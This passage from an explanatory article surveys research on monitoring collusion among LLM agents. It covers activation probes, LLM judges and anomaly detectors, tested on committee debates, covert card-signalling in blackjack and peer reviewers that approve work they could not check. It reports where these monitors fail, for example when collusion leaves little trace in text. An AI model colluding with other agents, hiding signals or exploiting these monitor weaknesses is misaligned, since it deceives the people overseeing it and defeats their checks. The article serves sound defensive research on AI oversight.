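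To train the probes, they had committees of four agents debate a choice between two options and then vote. In half the runs, two members had instructions to push the worse option and a private channel in which to plan. The researchers recorded each agent's activations during the public debate and trained a probe to separate colluders from honest members. The probe gives agent *j* the score

*sⱼ = zⱼ · d*

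where *zⱼ* is the agent's activations and *d* is the direction that best separates the two groups. A further rule turns the four scores into one for the committee. One such rule subtracts the average of the two lowest scores from the average of the two highest:

*S = ½(s₍₁₎ + s₍₂₎) − ½(s₍₃₎ + s₍₄₎)*

A large gap suggests that two members are up to something. Other rules take only the highest score or compare the agents' activations directly.

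Rose and colleagues tested the probes on four open models, the largest being Llama 3.1 70B from 2024. On new committee debates, most rules reached an AUROC of 1.00. They then used the same probes, without retraining, on six other kinds of collusion, such as slipping a security flaw past code reviewers. Averaged over all the rules, AUROC ranged from 0.64 to 0.87 depending on the model. On Llama, the best rule caught only 38% of these cases at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

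The probes did best on blackjack, where one player secretly tells another about the remaining cards through casual table talk. The best rule scored 0.99 or 1.00 on every model. But on GPT-OSS-20B, the rules' scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.99, and a developer wouldn't know in advance which rule to pick.

LLM judges read the table talk from the same 20 colluding and 20 honest games:

| Judge | Instructions | Colluding games flagged | Honest games flagged |
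|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | Watch for anything suspicious | 1 | 0 |
| Qwen3-32B | Description of the card-counting threat | 3 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Watch for anything suspicious | 20 | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Description of the card-counting threat | 19 | 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Description plus examples from similar games | 20 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Examples of committee collusion | 11 | 0 |

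So the text contained enough evidence for a fairly recent judge to detect the collusion, provided the judge knew what kind of signal to look for. When the judge was given examples from the committees, which the probes also learned from, it missed nearly half the colluding games.

Larger groups were harder for the probes. When the number of agents rose from four to eight and the number of colluders stayed at two, the gap rule's AUROC on the six other kinds of collusion fell from 0.88 to 0.58 on Qwen3-32B. On blackjack, the rule remained almost perfect, with an AUROC of 0.99 for four agents and 1.00 for eight.

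In all these tests, the colluders were following instructions. Rose and colleagues also tried an environment designed by another group, in which two agents review each other's work over ten rounds. A bug prevents them from sending enough text for a proper check, but some agents approve the work anyway. The researchers counted 229 of 480 rounds as collusive. An agent put the collusion into words in only 2 of those rounds, so a judge looking for an explicit agreement would have missed almost all of them.

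The probes transferred poorly to this environment. The best rule reached an AUROC of 0.73, another reached 0.64, and the other three did no better than chance. It is also unclear how much of this behaviour was collusion. Rose and colleagues acknowledge that the agents may have shown poor judgement, in which case there was no secret agreement for a judge or probe to find.

### What collusion probes detect

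In NARCBench's training runs, the colluders received an instruction to collude and the honest agents did not. A probe could therefore score perfectly by recognising the instruction, whether or not the agent followed it. Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, tested this possibility in November 2026. They ran 2,500 committee debates and 1,476 code reviews, mainly with Qwen3-14B, a small open model from 2025. Some of the agents and groups only looked collusive:

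- Refusers received the same instruction and private invitation as the colluders but turned them down.
- Honest coordinators compared notes in private to make sure the committee examined the evidence properly.
- Some agents openly preferred the option that colluders would have pushed.
- In some groups, the chair publicly favoured that option because of cost.

A probe trained with NARCBench's method could not distinguish colluders from refusers (AUROC 0.46) and barely distinguished colluders from honest coordinators (0.60). Mohsin and Rahman also rebuilt AcMAS, a detector that flags agents whose activations differ from normal. It flagged 88% of colluders, 85% of refusers and 76% of honest coordinators, but only 19% of ordinary agents.

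A probe trained with these lookalikes as negative examples caught 86% of collusion attempts at a 1% false-alarm rate. But when the researchers removed the instruction and the private messages from the text and scored the same public messages again, the probe's AUROC for separating colluders from refusers fell from 1.00 to 0.61. Part of that drop may come from showing the probe unfamiliar input, but the probe also flagged 59% of the runs in which colluders had received the instruction and not acted on it.

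Testing a monitor only after the committee has voted can also be misleading. At that point, a rule that flags any vote for the colluders' option reaches an AUROC of 0.99 on successful collusion, but the rule can't be applied before the vote. Two LLM judges, Qwen3-14B and Mistral-Small-24B, also fell from an AUROC of 0.97 after the vote to 0.67 before it. To prevent a bad decision, a monitor has to work before the vote, on failed attempts as well as successful ones.

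The third pitfall is to conclude that text monitors read badly when a probe outperforms them, since the text may contain little evidence of collusion. In 57% of attempts, no colluder argued for the chosen option in public before the vote. Mohsin and Rahman built a classifier that used the option each member publicly supported in each round, and it caught only 5% of attempts at a 1% false-alarm rate. They treat this as an upper limit for monitors that read the public debate. But the two LLM judges caught 10% and 25%, so wording and tone must contain some evidence beyond the members' public positions.

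The researchers tested whether activations reveal an agent's decision at all by giving agents identical instructions and letting them choose whether to collude. A probe trained on these choices caught 45% of attempts at the same false-alarm rate. It had the most trouble with honest coordinators, apparently because it responds to any private agreement.

They also fine-tuned some agents to pursue the colluders' goal without any instruction mentioning it. The probe trained with lookalikes still separated these agents from honestly trained ones, with an AUROC of 0.995. The probe can therefore detect more than an instruction in the text, though it may be detecting traces of the training material. At its usual threshold, however, it flagged 21% of groups with honestly trained agents.

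Mohsin and Rahman also tested their probe on runs released by the creators of the peer-review environment. The agents in these runs colluded openly, and a simple word classifier reached an AUROC of 0.89, while the probe scored 0.50. Collusion on the same kind of task can therefore be obvious in the text or almost absent from it, and neither kind of monitor is reliable in both cases.

### What each method needs

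| Method | What it needs | Who can supply it | Privacy cost | False alarms in tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stateful monitor | Conversations from many accounts | The company that runs the service | Stores users' conversations and gives a judge text from several users at once | 1.5–4.3% of ordinary conversations |
| LumiMAS | About 2,000 normal runs, plus some known failures | The developer of the system | Stores complete logs, though simulated runs can replace real customers' | 27% of normal runs on average |
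| Collusion probes | Activations from every agent | Whoever runs the models | Activations may reveal what an agent has read | 2.5–4% after moving to a new task with a threshold set for 1% |

None of these studies measured the loss of privacy. The loss is most obvious with the stateful monitor, because a judge deciding on one customer's request reads what other customers wrote. A company could delete names and keep conversations only briefly, but removing too much would also remove the similarities that link accounts.

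A shop that rents its models from OpenAI or Anthropic can keep logs and collect normal runs, but it can't see their activations. The model provider could run the probes instead. If the desk's agents use models from several providers, or a customer sends her own shopping agent, no single company has the activations of all the agents.

These systems still depend heavily on LLM judges. The stateful monitor needs one to score requests and to decide whether a cluster of refund claims points to fraud or a faulty shipment. *LumiMAS* needs one to dismiss false alarms, and judges were better than its combined detector at finding bias and poisoned data.

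An alarm from a collusion probe also needs a follow-up, since the agent may have refused to collude. A judge could read the agents' messages and actions to check what they did next. If the operator controls the agents' instructions, the judge can also check them for an instruction to collude. The probe is more useful when the harmful goal came from fine-tuning, because then there is no such instruction to find.
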